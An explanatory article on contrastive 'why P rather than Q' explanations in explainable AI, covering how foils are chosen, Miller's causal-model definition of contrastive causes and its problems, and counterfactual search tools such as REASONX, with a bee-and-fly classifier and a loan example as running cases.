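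The models' foil choices were also only loosely related to their own expectations. If a model inferred foils as people seem to, its judgements about what could have happened instead should predict which foils it chose. These judgements predicted foils to some extent for GPT-5.2 and Llama-3.1-70B, less for Mistral-7B and hardly at all for Qwen2.5-7B. In the analysis of individual choices, none of the three kinds of judgement predicted any model's foils better than treating the alternatives as equally likely. Besch and Gerstenberg conclude that people who ask a chatbot why-questions may need to state the foil.

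That advice is sensible, but the experiment is weak evidence of what current models can do. Two of the four models are small, all four have successors, and they had to answer with a single letter, so they couldn't reason through what the questioner might have expected. The researchers suggest asking models to reason step by step in future work.

### Automatic defaults

Many explanation programs choose the foil by a fixed rule instead of trying to infer it. Van der Waa, Robeer and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees*, explain a classifier's output by training a small decision tree to distinguish the foil from everything else. In all their tests, the foil was the class the classifier rated second most likely. They acknowledge that this may not be the contrast the user wants, and suggest that users could name the foil or that the program could learn from feedback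 which foil people mean in different situations.

This default most resembles prior expectation, the weakest of the three predictors in Besch and Gerstenberg's experiment. The classifier ranks the classes by probability, and removing the top class leaves the order of the others unchanged. The procedure has no step that corresponds to a reader reconsidering Sally and Frank after hearing who opened the window. The expectation is also the classifier's, not the user's, and the two may differ most when the output is surprising.

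Another common default is the nearest other class, which resembles closeness. A program might look for the nearest branch of a decision tree that leads to a different class, or for a similar input with a different label. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) object that such foils are "model-centric", because what is close in the model may not be what a person would have considered. These comparisons are only analogies, since Besch and Gerstenberg asked about human actions, not class labels, but they give no reason to think that either default will usually find the user's foil.

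A program can also avoid choosing a foil by including every plausible one. *Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions* covers systems that reach conclusions by weighing arguments that attack one another. When the user names no foil, the default is every argument that directly attacks the conclusion. In the paper's example, a system concludes that an online shop is fraudulent, and two possible exceptions count against that conclusion. A user who asks about one exception gets only the reason that defeats it, such as that the shop isn't registered. The default gives the reasons against both exceptions, which is the same explanation the system would give without any contrast. This is safe, but the explanation loses the brevity that makes a foil useful.

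Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues (2023), in *Influence of context on users' views about explanations for decision-tree predictions*, derive the foil from statistics the user has seen. In one example, a decision tree gives a child priority admission to a childcare centre. Among children whose current childcare is good, 54% go on the waiting list and only 11% get priority, so a user who has seen these figures might expect "waiting list". They begin the explanation by acknowledging that expectation, then state that the outcome is different for children who also have average health and parents in challenging jobs. The foil is still a prior expectation, but it is a better guess at the user's view than the classifier's second choice would be. Maruf and colleagues don't claim to have identified what users expected.

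### Predicting the foil or asking for it

Buçinca and colleagues used a separate model to predict what laypeople would choose. Their task was to pick the best of seven exercises for a fictional person. They trained the model on choices people had made without help, and the foil was the exercise it ranked highest other than the one the AI recommended. For a 62-year-old woman who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible, the AI recommended pilates and the foil was resistance training. Users saw a message that many people would choose resistance training, so a user who had thought of swimming could tell that the comparison wasn't with their own choice.

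The experiment compared predicted foils with random ones and with the participants' own answers. Participants who saw predicted foils learned more about the task than those who saw random foils, but the difference was only marginally significant. Learning and accuracy did not differ significantly between participants who saw predicted foils and those who gave their own answer first. Having to answer first made people feel less competent, less autonomous and less connected to the AI. This counts against asking users for the foil every time, but less against asking only when they are surprised. The participants had to solve each problem before seeing a recommendation, which is much more work than telling a robot where you expected the cake to be.

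The prediction model was the same for everyone, and personalized models might do better. *Explanations, expectations and empirical studies* (Riveiro, 2024) lists a project that would use eye-tracking to predict the foil. Jönköping University's *How to Tailor Explanations from AI Systems to Users' Expectations* describes related work on modelling users' expectations, with case studies of clinicians and teachers.

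Spillner and colleagues propose a method that doesn't require knowing the foil. If the user is surprised, the robot must have relied on some fact or rule that she doesn't know or doesn't accept, and it should tell her that fact or rule. She may not know that the cake is too big for the fridge, or that it is cool outside today. Or she may know both but think that a cake shouldn't be left on a patio. The robot uses its record of earlier conversations and other information about her to estimate which parts of its reasoning she already shares. This also addresses why she expected something else, which identifying the foil would not. However, the method is designed for systems that reason with explicit facts and rules, and a neural network normally has no such facts and rules to search.

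### Whether the user wants a contrast at all

A system that always supplies a foil will sometimes answer a question nobody asked. In *EUCA* (2021), a study of what end users want from explanations, participants were less interested in an explanation when the prediction matched their expectations. One said they might "not even waste my time" checking it. A few still wanted reasons, for example to defend a house price to a sceptical buyer. By contrast, *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites a finding by Lim and Dey that people ask for contrastive explanations more often when an application's behaviour seems inappropriate.

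Maruf and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked 83 people to guess an outcome before seeing the prediction and two explanations of it. In a task about telephone customers, participants preferred the explanation that addressed a contrary expectation only if their own guess had differed from the prediction. In the childcare task, they preferred it whatever they had guessed, but those who had guessed correctly also rated it as containing more irrelevant, misleading or contradictory information than the plain explanation.

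Knowing the foil may still not be enough to produce a suitable explanation. In *'That's (not) the output I expected!'* (2021), Maria Riveiro and Serge Thill showed 181 people a text classifier's outputs with explanations. Some explanations gave the reasons for the output, and others gave the reasons the classifier had chosen that output instead of another. The first kind suited people whose expectations matched the output. When the output was unexpected, neither kind seemed appropriate, though the contrastive explanations contained some of what people needed.

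In *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems* (2022), Riveiro and Thill asked people what they would like to be told. When the output was as expected, most wanted no explanation. When it was unexpected, those who chose from a list disagreed about what they wanted, while those who answered in their own words slightly favoured an account of how the system works internally. This may be because Riveiro, in the hypotheses for the first study, treats unexpected outputs as incorrect ones. If a classifier mislabels a text, a user who knows the right label may be more interested in what went wrong inside the system than in how the two labels differ.

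## How can a contrast question be defined in a causal model?

A system that has a foil must still work out which differences answer the question. Under Lipton's Difference Condition, an explanation must cite a cause of P whose counterpart for Q is missing, but Lipton left open how to find the causes and which events correspond. Miller addressed both problems by restating the condition in a structural causal model, the framework in which the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl define causes. In such a model, we can calculate whether something is a cause, and two events correspond if they are different values of the same variable, such as four wings and two wings.

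### Variables, equations and interventions

A structural causal model consists of variables and equations. Each equation gives the value of one variable in terms of the variables that influence it. Variables with an equation are endogenous, and the others are exogenous, meaning their values come from outside the model. A context, written *u*, assigns a value to every exogenous variable. If no variable depends on itself, either directly or through other variables, the context determines the value of every variable.

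The six endogenous variables in Miller's model *M* of the arthropod classifier are the five features and the output. An exogenous variable represents the animal in the image and determines the features. The table serves as the equation for the output.

An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value. For example, "wings ← 2" gives the animal two wings whatever the image shows, and everything that doesn't depend on the wings stays as it was. If the image shows a bee, the output after this intervention is "Unknown", which we can write as

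(*M*, *u*) ⊨ [wings ← 2] (output = Unknown).

The symbol ⊨ means that the statement on its right is true in the model and context on its left.

### Actual causes

Under the "but-for" test, the usual test of causation in law, A caused B if B would not have happened without A. The test fails when something else would have caused B anyway. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, discusses a standard example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown hers, so her throw fails the test even though it is plainly a cause.

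Halpern's definition, the third version of one he first proposed with Pearl, solves this by letting us hold some variables at the values they actually had. Let X stand for one or more variables and x for their actual values. Then X = x is an actual cause of P if it meets three conditions:

- AC1. X = x and P are both true: (*M*, *u*) ⊨ (X = x) ∧ P.
- AC2. There are other values x′ for X, and a possibly empty set H of other variables with actual values h, such that P would be false if X had the values x′ while H kept the values h: (*M*, *u*) ⊨ [X ← x′, H ← h] ¬P.
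- AC3. X is minimal, so no smaller part of it meets AC1 and AC2.

To apply this to Suzy, we need variables in the model for whether each rock hits the bottle. Billy's rock did not hit it. If we hold that fact fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle stays whole, so her throw is a cause. Nothing similar works for Billy's throw, because Suzy's rock hits the bottle whatever he does.

AC3 separates whole causes from parts of causes. Suppose lightning strikes a dry forest, an arsonist drops a match, and the forest burns down. If the fire needed both, each is an actual cause, since removing either one prevents the fire. If either was enough, the forest still burns when only one is removed, so the only actual cause is the lightning and the match together, and each is just a part of it. Miller uses "partial cause" for any part of an actual cause, including the whole.

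The output "bee" is like the fire that needed both causes. All five features must be right for the output to be "bee", so each feature is an actual cause by itself. A pair of features is not an actual cause, because it is not minimal.

### From a cause to a pair of causes

In Miller's definition, the thing to be explained is a pair ⟨P, Q⟩, and the cause is also a pair, ⟨X = x, X = y⟩. Both halves are about the same variables. The first half gives their actual values, and the second gives values they would have had in a case where Q happened. For a counterfactual question, "why P rather than Q?", such a pair is a contrastive cause if it meets five conditions:

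- CC1. X = x is a partial cause of P in the actual situation.
- CC2. Q is false in the actual situation.
- CC3. There is some intervention after which X = y is a partial cause of Q.
- CC4. Every variable in X has different values in x and y.
- CC5. X is maximal, so no larger set of variables meets CC1 to CC4.

CC3 constructs the hypothetical foil case. CC4 expresses the Difference Condition, and CC5 prevents the answer from leaving out part of the difference.

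For "why bee rather than fly?", all five features meet CC1, and CC2 holds because the output is not "fly". To meet CC3, we give the animal in the image no stinger and two wings. The output becomes "fly", and each of the five feature values is now a cause of "fly". CC4 then excludes the legs, the number of eyes and the type of eyes, which have not changed. Two pairs remain:

- ⟨stinger = yes, stinger = no⟩
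- ⟨wings = 4, wings = 2⟩

Miller lists these as separate contrastive causes, as his conditions require. A single pair covering both features would fail CC1, because the stinger and the wings together are not part of any actual cause of "bee".

### One cause or two?

If we change only the wings, the output is "Unknown", which is neither the fact nor the foil. Removing only the stinger has the same effect, and the output becomes "fly" only if we change both. The formal conditions give two causes with one part each. This fits badly with Miller's informal description of a contrastive cause, in which the difference between the two halves is the minimum number of changes needed to make the foil true. That minimum is two for "fly", so the description suggests one cause with two parts.

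Separate pairs are harmless if the question is only how the two cases differ, but they are misleading as advice on what to change, because neither change alone produces "fly".

Miller's first theorem is meant to connect the separate causes to the foil. If we choose as many of the contrastive causes as possible without giving any variable two values, and set the chosen variables to their foil values, then according to the theorem Q is true and P is false. This works in the arthropod table because the choice includes both the stinger and the wings.

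The theorem can fail when there is more than one kind of fly. Suppose the table had a second row for "fly", with six legs, no stinger, three compound eyes and no wings. The contrastive causes of "bee rather than fly" would then include the loss of the stinger, a change to three eyes, a change to two wings and a change to no wings. If we choose three eyes and two wings, the resulting animal matches neither kind of fly, so the output is "Unknown". The theorem holds only if all the chosen values come from the same foil case, which the conditions don't guarantee. The problem can also arise with image classifiers, since they give the label "fly" to many different images.

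### Assuming that exactly one of P and Q holds

Another of Miller's theorems links contrastive causes to ordinary ones by formalising Lipton's remark that to explain why P rather than Q is to give a certain type of explanation of P, *given* that P or Q happened. Suppose we restrict the model so that exactly one of P and Q is true in every case it allows. According to the theorem, X = x is an actual cause of P in the restricted model if and only if it is the first half of a contrastive cause of ⟨P, Q⟩ in the full model. If so, an existing program that finds ordinary causes could answer contrast questions unmodified, as long as someone restricted the model first.

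In the arthropod example, the natural way to restrict the model is to allow only the bee and fly rows. An animal with a stinger and two wings is then no longer possible, and the output can change from "bee" only to "fly". The actual cause of "bee" is therefore the stinger and the wings together. These are the right features, but they are grouped differently from those in Miller's own example. In his proof, Miller assumes that a cause in the restricted model is at least part of a cause in the full model, which is not true here.

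We can get the same joint answer from the full model by asking for the actual causes of the output *not being "fly"*. Either the stinger or the four wings would have been enough to prevent "fly", just as either the lightning or the match could have started the fire. We therefore have to change both the stinger and the number of wings to get "fly".

| Event to explain | Actual causes among the features |
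|---|---|
| The output is "bee" | Five separate causes, one for each feature |
| The output is "bee" and not "fly" | The same five causes |
| The output is not "fly" | One cause, the stinger and the wings together |

The second row shows Temple's reading of the contrast question, which has the same answer as the plain question. The third row gives the complete difference between the bee and the fly.

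*Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) defines the responsibility of a feature value as 1/(1 + *k*), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before changing this feature changes the label. A value that is not a cause has responsibility 0. Responsibility also depends on which label is being explained. For the label "bee", the wings and the legs both have responsibility 1. For the label "not fly", the wings have responsibility 1/2, because the stinger must change too, and the legs have responsibility 0.

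### Foils that cannot happen

If no intervention can make Q true, nothing meets CC3, so there is no contrastive cause. For example, someone might ask why the output was "bee" rather than "moth" when the classifier has no "moth" label. Miller considers this the right result. The questioner needs to hear that the foil was impossible, and a list of differences would suggest that it was possible.

"Impossible" here means impossible in the model. CC3 allows any intervention on the variables, however far-fetched. A background constraint would be needed to exclude foil cases such as a loan applicant who has become twenty years younger.

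### When both cases are actual

Bi-factual questions, which ask why one case led to P but another led to Q, have a simpler definition because nobody has to construct the foil case. If the same model handled both inputs, the definition has four conditions: X = x must be a partial cause of P in the first context, X = y must be a partial cause of Q in the second, every variable in X must differ between them, and X must be maximal. For an image J of a bee and an image K of a fly, the result is again the stinger pair and the wings pair. The second value in each pair comes from image K, so the explanation cannot mix features from two kinds of fly.

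Miller presents all his definitions as versions of Lipton's Difference Condition, but the bi-factual definition is closer to it than the counterfactual one. This is because condition CC3 of the counterfactual definition relies on a hypothetical history in which Q occurred, as Lewis's test does.

P and Q can also be the same output. A user who expected two images to get different labels may ask why both were labelled "bee". For this reason, Miller does not require the two outputs in a bi-factual question to exclude each other.

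If the model has changed between the two cases, the answer may have to include an equation. Each half of the cause then contains equations as well as values, and anything the two halves share is left out. In Miller's example, an old model labels a five-legged bee "Unknown", while an extended model, which also receives a person's annotation of the image, labels it "bee". The answer includes the annotation and the old and new equations for the output, but not the five legs, which are the same in both cases.

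### What the questioner already knows

A cause that the questioner already knows about doesn't explain anything to her. Halpern and Pearl therefore represent her knowledge as a set K of contexts that she considers possible, and an explanation has to rule some of them out. Miller adapts this to contrast questions with four further conditions:

- CE1. In every context in K, P is true and Q is false, so she accepts what happened.
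- CE2. The pair is a contrastive cause in every context in K where X = x is true. Here Miller uses a looser kind of cause, which need not be minimal.
- CE3. No smaller set of variables meets CE2.
- CE4. X = x is true in some contexts in K and false in others, so she learns something from it. A similar requirement applies to X = y.

Miller illustrates this with an image of a seven-legged spider, for which the output is "Unknown". The questioner knows that the animal has eight eyes and no stinger, but is unsure about its other features. If she asks why the output was "Unknown" rather than "spider", the explanation is ⟨legs = 7, legs = 8⟩.

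Under these conditions, "why bee rather than fly?" has no explanation for anyone who knows the table and accepts that the output was "bee". Only one combination of features produces "bee", so that person can deduce that the animal has a stinger and four wings. No context in K lacks these features, so CE4 fails. Miller reaches a similar result in an example about planning software and accepts it, because a person who can infer the answer doesn't need to be told. But a real user could know the table without having made the deduction.

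Someone who doesn't know the table needs a more general version, in which K contains possible models as well as possible contexts. An explanation then also includes a formula about how the model works, such as "six legs, no stinger, five compound eyes and two wings give 'fly'". This version distinguishes a person who hasn't noticed the stinger from one who doesn't know how many wings flies have in this system, because their sets K differ.

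K can represent doubt, but not a firmly held false belief. If the questioner is mistakenly certain that flies have four wings, then flies have four wings in every model in K, and an explanation that can only remove models from K will not correct her.

In *Explaining Image Classifiers*, Chockler and Halpern (2024) also use the set of contexts to explain why a classifier found no tumour in a brain scan. Tumours are rare, so the classifier will label almost any scan with a given pixel value "no tumour", and a single unimportant pixel can appear to explain the label. They propose calculating the probabilities from scans of patients whose doctors suspect a tumour. One can also limit the set to scans that differ only in the most suspicious regions. The explanation then resembles that of a radiologist, who would point to those regions and say why they don't contain a tumour.

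### Repairing the definition

The looser kind of cause in CE2 would solve the problem with the stinger and the wings. It doesn't have to be minimal, so the two features can form a single pair, and CC5 requires them to. But it also admits irrelevant features. Suppose the images also had a background colour that the classifier ignores. Changing the stinger, the wings and the colour together would still turn "bee" into "fly", so the maximal pair would include the colour.

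McAreavey and Liu (2023), in *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations*, found similar faults and traced them to the definition of ordinary explanation that Miller had built on, which Halpern and Pearl published in 2005 and Halpern has since replaced. In one of their examples, lightning is enough to start a forest fire, but a dropped match starts one only if benzine has been spilled. The questioner knows that lightning struck, and that there was benzine if anyone dropped a match. She asks why there was a fire rather than no fire. Miller's definition allows four explanations. One, which McAreavey and Liu call "seemingly nonsensical", is that nobody dropped a match, whereas somebody could have. None of the four includes the lightning, which she already knows about.

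They propose two replacements. One uses Halpern's newer (2016) definition of explanation, under which the cited facts must be enough to bring about P in every context in K, but only one of them has to be part of an actual cause. In the forest example, this rules out the absurd answer and allows "lightning rather than no lightning", which counts as trivial because she knows it, and "a match rather than no match", which she does not know.

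The other replacement uses a definition by Borner, who objects that Halpern's newer one lets explanations omit facts the questioner could deduce. Halpern's definition allows "someone dropped a match" as an explanation of the fire, because the questioner could deduce that there was benzine. Borner thinks such explanations are like riddles. When the question is simply why there was a fire, his definition cites the match and the benzine together. In McAreavey and Liu's contrastive version, however, they become two separate pairs, as the stinger and the wings do in Miller's example.

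McAreavey and Liu also show that Miller's definition and both replacements share one structure. We take a partial explanation of P and a partial explanation of Q after some intervention, require them to give different values to the same variables, and make the set of variables as large as possible. This structure works with any definition of ordinary explanation. The equivalence holds only if P and Q are never both true in a context in K, an assumption that Miller's proof used but his theorem did not state.

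As McAreavey and Liu point out, a contrastive definition of this kind can therefore be no better than the ordinary definition it contains. Their work doesn't settle the problem of the stinger and the wings, because the foil in their contrastive example is simply "no fire", so preventing the fact is the same as reaching the foil. The arthropod classifier has a third possibility, "Unknown", so preventing the fact need not produce the foil. Halpern writes that he knows no convincing way to argue that a definition of causation is the right one, and that the best anyone can do is show that it is useful. By that standard, Miller's conditions are useful for finding which features differ, but they need an extra requirement that the changes, made together, produce Q.

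### What a causal model of a classifier leaves out

The arthropod model has only two layers of equations. The context determines the features, and the features determine the output. Researchers often model real classifiers this way. Chockler and Halpern describe an image classifier whose pixels all influence the output but not each other, and *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* (2025) treats classifiers in general as models with this structure. Researchers can use such a model without knowing how the network works inside, because they only need to change the inputs and run the network again.

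Causation is also simpler in this kind of model. Condition AC2 of Halpern's definition lets us hold other variables at their actual values, but if the features don't influence each other, they keep those values anyway. We then only have to find the smallest sets of features whose change alters the output.

This simplicity is a problem when a model's inner steps matter. If we describe the broken bottle using only the two throws and the result, Suzy and Billy play identical roles, and the actual cause is both throws together. Suzy's throw is a cause by itself only if the model includes which rock hit the bottle. Similarly, a causal model with only a network's inputs and output can't distinguish a feature the network used from one that would have served as a backup.

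A causal model with only one equation for the output is least useful for questions about two versions of a network. Suppose both versions receive the same image and give different labels. The only available answer is that the equation changed, which the user already knew from hearing that there was a new version. A more useful answer would need separate equations for steps inside the network.

Such models also leave out dependencies among the inputs. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) includes these dependencies and gives the example of a network that predicts whether a loan applicant will default. In the causal model, income can affect expenses, both can affect cashflow, and negative cashflow without a guarantor can leave the bank with unsecured exposure. One applicant has a high income, high expenses, negative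 cashflow, no guarantor and no unsecured exposure. The network gives her a risk of 0.66, and 0.5 or more counts as high.

Lowering her expenses reduces the risk to 0.41, so high expenses are a cause of the "high risk" label. Her negative cashflow is also a cause, but changing it alone does not make her low-risk, because the equations then imply that she has unsecured exposure. She becomes low-risk if we also hold the exposure at its actual value of none, so this case needs the clause that lets us hold variables fixed.

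Strobel and colleagues then studied a network that flags households receiving US food assistance for a review of possible payment errors. They based the causal model on the programme's regulations. When they treated the inputs as independent instead, the median number of causes for a flagged household rose from 23 to 50, and 14.9% of the causes found this way were spurious. In tests on artificial models, treating the inputs as independent recovered only 33% of the true minimal causes. Of the results it returned, 74.3% changed the output but included more variables than necessary.

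These figures depend on the researchers' causal model of the inputs being correct, because that model determines what counts as spurious. A different reading of the regulations could change the count. The method also requires every variable to have just two values, so it couldn't represent the number of wings in the arthropod table without recoding it.

Whether the model should include the dependencies between inputs depends on the question. A network calculates its output from its input values, regardless of whether high expenses led to the negative cashflow, so a developer who wants to know which inputs affected the output can treat them as independent. But a loan applicant who asks why she was rated high-risk rather than low-risk probably wants to know how things could have gone differently *for her*. A foil case that keeps her income and expenses but gives her a cashflow she could not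 have had with them describes an applicant who could not exist.

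## How is a contrast case written as a constraint?

A real classifier gives the label "fly" to many inputs, so a program has to search for a suitable one before comparing it with a bee. Someone must first specify which output the contrast case should have and which cases are acceptable.

State and colleagues trace this kind of search to *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017). Wachter and colleagues argued that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, contains no legally binding right to an explanation of automated decisions, but that organisations should explain them anyway and can do so without revealing how their models work. A bank could tell a rejected applicant that her income was £30,000 and that with £45,000 she would have received the loan. Ideally, the explanation changes the applicant's details as little as possible. The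 search for the new details takes this form:

min over *x*′, max over λ: λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

- *x* is the actual input, and *x*′ is the input the program is looking for.
- *f*(*x*′) is the model's numerical output for *x*′, and *y*′ is the target output. The squared difference between them is zero only if *x*′ reaches the target.
- *d*(*x*, *x*′) is the distance between the two inputs, for example the sum of the changes in all the features.
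- λ determines how much missing the target counts compared with moving away from *x*.

To see what λ does, suppose a lender gives each applicant two scores, x₁ and x₂, and approves the loan if they add up to at least 5. An applicant has the scores (2, 2), and x₁ cannot change. If *f* is the total and the target is 5, then with λ = 1 the program minimises (x₂′ − 3)² + (x₂′ − 2). The best x₂′ is 2.5, which brings the total to only 4.5. With λ = 5 the best x₂′ is 2.9. For any λ of at least ½ it is 3 − 1/(2λ), so every fixed λ leaves the total slightly below 5, and the lender would still refuse her.

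This condition is a soft penalty, because an input can miss the target but raises the objective by doing so. Maximising over λ makes the penalty unlimited, so only inputs that reach the target remain candidates. The problem is then to minimise *d*(*x*, *x*′) subject to the hard constraint *f*(*x*′) = *y*′. Artelt and Hammer (2020) use this second form in *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations*, with a class label as the target.

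Hard constraints and soft penalties behave differently when the foil is impossible. If the foil is the missing label "moth", no input satisfies the hard constraint, and a program that can establish this can report it. A search with a soft penalty still returns the input that came closest. The hard constraint also works directly with labels, whereas the squared difference needs numbers and can't be computed from labels such as "bee" and "fly". A soft penalty is more practical for a large neural network, where solving the constraint exactly may take too long but a program can reduce the penalty step by step. Someone then has to check that the result has the target output.

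### What a contrast constraint can fix

A contrast constraint can express any of the comparisons below, where *s* is a numerical score the model produces and *g* is a second model.

| Contrast case | Constraint | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A named class Q | *f*(*x*′) = Q | "rather than fly" |
| Any class but P | *f*(*x*′) ≠ P | "rather than anything else" |
| A set of classes *S* | *f*(*x*′) ∈ *S* | "rather than fly or beetle" |
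| A score of at least *t* | *s*(*x*′) ≥ *t* | "rather than a credit score of 600 or more" |
| A reference input *r* | *x*′ = *r* | "when that other image got 'fly'" |
| A second model *g* | *x*′ = *x* and *g*(*x*′) = Q | "when last month's model gave 'fly'" |

In the first four rows, the constraint applies to a second input, *x*′, not the actual input. Searching for an input with the output "fly" differs from searching for one with the output "beetle", so this avoids the problem with Temple's reading of contrast questions, in which the foil added nothing to the fact.

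The constraint "any class but P" is the same as naming the other class when there are two classes, but with more classes the two constraints can give very different answers. For example, the bee's nearest neighbours have the output "Unknown", and the nearest fly is further away.

A set of classes is ambiguous as a contrast case. An input in *either* class satisfies the constraint *f*(*x*′) ∈ {fly, beetle}, so a search for the nearest one returns the fly and gives no information about beetles. But a person who asks "why bee rather than fly or beetle?" may want to know what separates the bee from both. To answer that question, the program has to solve the problem once for each class and keep the differences common to all the solutions, which here are the stinger and the wings. The phrase "rather than any other fruit" in the question about Adam's apple has the same ambiguity.

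A score threshold is useful when the output is a number, or when barely crossing a class boundary isn't enough. An applicant may want to know what would get her clearly approved, since a case on the boundary could fail after a small change to her circumstances or to the model.

The last two rows of the table encode bi-factual questions, for which *x*′ already exists and the program only has to choose which differences to report. When the question is about a second model, both models receive the same input, so the program can instead search for the range of inputs on which they disagree.

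### Which cases are acceptable

Wachter and colleagues recognised that the smallest change is not always the most helpful one, and that it matters whether a person can change the feature in question. They left the choice of a suitable distance to later work. Background constraints handle part of this problem. State and colleagues give formulas for several kinds:

- A feature cannot change: birthplace′ = birthplace.
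- A feature can change in only one direction: age′ ≥ age.
- A feature changes only as a result of another, as when the same amount appears in euros and in dollars and one must equal the other times the exchange rate.
- A feature has to stay within a sensible range: 0 ≤ age′ ≤ 120.

Some features can't be constrained by a range alone. A credit file might record the number of months since the last missed payment, but use a special code for people who have never missed one. A search that treats the code as a number could suggest a value halfway between the code and a real month count. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (Russell, 2019) handles features that take either a value from a continuous range or one of several separate states. Its set of constraints, which Russell calls a "mixed polytope", guarantees that every answer corresponds to a possible record.

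Even when each value is possible by itself, the combination may be unlike anything in the data. This happens easily with images, where tiny changes to many pixels can alter the label without visibly changing the picture. The results are called adversarial examples. Artelt and Hammer describe earlier work that excludes such inputs by requiring the new input to have a minimum likelihood under a model of the data.

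A solver treats contrast and background constraints the same way, because it only has to satisfy all of them together. If the search fails, though, the user needs to know whether no input gets this label at all, or none does while her age and income stay the same. In the second case, she may want to lift one of those restrictions. A program can distinguish the two cases by first solving the problem with the contrast constraint alone and then adding the background constraints.

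### Finding the case

A linear classifier adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold, so requiring a particular label gives a linear inequality. The distance contains absolute values, which are not linear. The standard solution is to add a variable tᵢ for each feature *i*, require that xᵢ′ − xᵢ ≤ tᵢ and xᵢ − xᵢ′ ≤ tᵢ, and minimise the sum of the tᵢ. At the minimum, each tᵢ equals the size of the change in that feature. A categorical feature such as employment status (employed, self-employed or retired) becomes three variables that must each be 0 or 1 and add up to 1.

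Mixed-integer programming solvers handle this combination of linear constraints with some whole-number variables. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2018), by Ustun, Spangher and Liu, takes this approach, and so does Russell. He produces several different explanations by adding a constraint that rules out the answer already found and solving the problem again.

Other programs, such as MACE from *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (2019), translate the problem into logical formulas and pass them to an off-the-shelf "satisfiability modulo theories" solver. The solver determines whether any values make a formula true, and the formula can combine arithmetic with "and", "or" and "not". To find the nearest case, the program adds a limit on the distance and tries different limits. For the bee, the formula "the output is 'fly' and at most one feature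 changes" has no solution. Raising the limit to two changes gives a solution, the animal with no stinger and two wings, so this is the nearest fly.

An exact solver can prove that no closer case exists, but only if the whole classifier can be written as constraints. The foil trees of van der Waa and colleagues don't require this encoding. Their program samples inputs around the one to be explained, labels them with the classifier, and trains a small decision tree on the results. It then finds the leaf containing the actual input and the closest leaf labelled as the foil, measuring distance by the number of tests between them. The explanation consists of the tests on which the two paths differ.

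The answer depends on the sample. Suppose the tree learned to recognise flies from only the four animals in the arthropod table. It could classify all four correctly by checking for five eyes and then for a stinger, so its answer to "why bee rather than fly?" would be the stinger alone. It would not test the wings, so it would misclassify a four-winged animal without a stinger as a fly. Artelt and Hammer make the related objection that sampling around an input works less well as the number of features grows, because the same number of samples has to cover a much larger space.

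### REASONX

REASONX, the tool by State and colleagues, combines the two approaches. It reasons exactly about a decision tree, which can be the model itself or a surrogate that imitates another model. Each path through the tree is a series of tests that must all come out a certain way, so the tool can represent it as a set of linear constraints. The whole tree is a list of these alternative paths. The actual input and each contrast case have separate variables for their features, and the user can write constraints that link them.

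A user's question becomes an expression built from seven operators.

| Operator | Effect |
|---|---|
| inst | Lists the paths that give a case a certain label with at least a certain confidence |
| {*U*} | Adds the user's own constraints |
| cross | Combines constraints that must hold together |
| sat | Discards combinations that no values can satisfy |
| π | Keeps only the features or cases of interest |
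| inf | Minimises a distance |
| relax | Replaces a strict inequality such as *x* < 3 with *x* ≤ 3 − ε, where ε is tiny |

Every operator returns another set of linear constraints, so the user can use one answer in her next question. She can also withdraw a constraint and ask again.

The lender's rule is a decision tree with only one test, whether x₁ + x₂ is below 5, and State and colleagues work through the same numbers. The input is (2, 2), and x₁ must stay the same. The tool proceeds as follows:

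1. The operator "inst" gives x₁ + x₂ < 5 for the actual input and x₁′ + x₂′ ≥ 5 for the contrast case.
2. The user's constraints add x₁ = 2, x₂ = 2 and x₁′ = x₁.
3. "Cross" combines all of these, and "sat" confirms that some values satisfy them.
4. Since x₁′ is 2, x₂′ must be at least 3. Projecting onto the contrast case with π gives the region x₁′ = 2, x₂′ ≥ 3.
5. "Inf" finds the nearest point in that region, which is (2, 3), at a distance of 1.

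The answer changes if we alter one condition at a time.

| Change | Contrast region | Nearest case |
|---|---|---|
| None | x₁′ = 2, x₂′ ≥ 3 | (2, 3) |
| x₁ may change | x₁′ + x₂′ ≥ 5 | Any point on the line from (2, 3) to (3, 2) |
| x₂′ may be at most 2.5 | Empty | None |
| A second tree, with its test at 6, must agree | x₁′ = 2, x₂′ ≥ 4 | (2, 4) |
| The input's x₂ is unknown | x₁′ = 2, x₂′ ≥ 3 | (2, 3), from an input just below it |

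When x₁ may change, infinitely many cases tie for nearest, because raising either score by 1, or both by amounts that add up to 1, gives the same distance. REASONX can break the tie by minimising the largest change in any one feature instead, which makes (2.5, 2.5) the nearest case. The contrast and background constraints are the same under both distances, so only the preference order distinguishes raising one score by a full point from raising both by half a point.

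The last row shows an under-specified input, where the user gives only some of the values. The applicant's first score is 2, and her second could be anything below 3, since the lender refused her. The distance to the contrast region can be arbitrarily small but never zero, so the plain minimisation has no solution. "Relax" solves this by keeping x₂ at least ε below 3. The nearest pair is then an applicant with (2, 3 − ε) and a contrast case with (2, 3).

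That pair describes only the matching applicant who needs the smallest change. An applicant with a second score of 0 needs a much larger one, and the region x₂′ ≥ 3 is more useful to her than the nearest pair. Under-specified questions generally suit someone who wants to understand a rule for a group of cases. State and colleagues give the example of a cup of water in a room at −10 degrees with a heater. Most tools would need a value for how much warmth the heater adds, but REASONX can derive that the water is liquid if the heater adds between 10 and 110 degrees.

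### Several regions, cases and models

A larger tree can have several leaves with the foil's label. REASONX finds the nearest case in each leaf and reports each with its distance. In one demonstration it returned two cases, at distances of 0.18 and 0.89. Because it searches leaf by leaf, every answer satisfies all the tests on a single path, which rules out the mixtures of two kinds of fly that made Miller's theorem fail.

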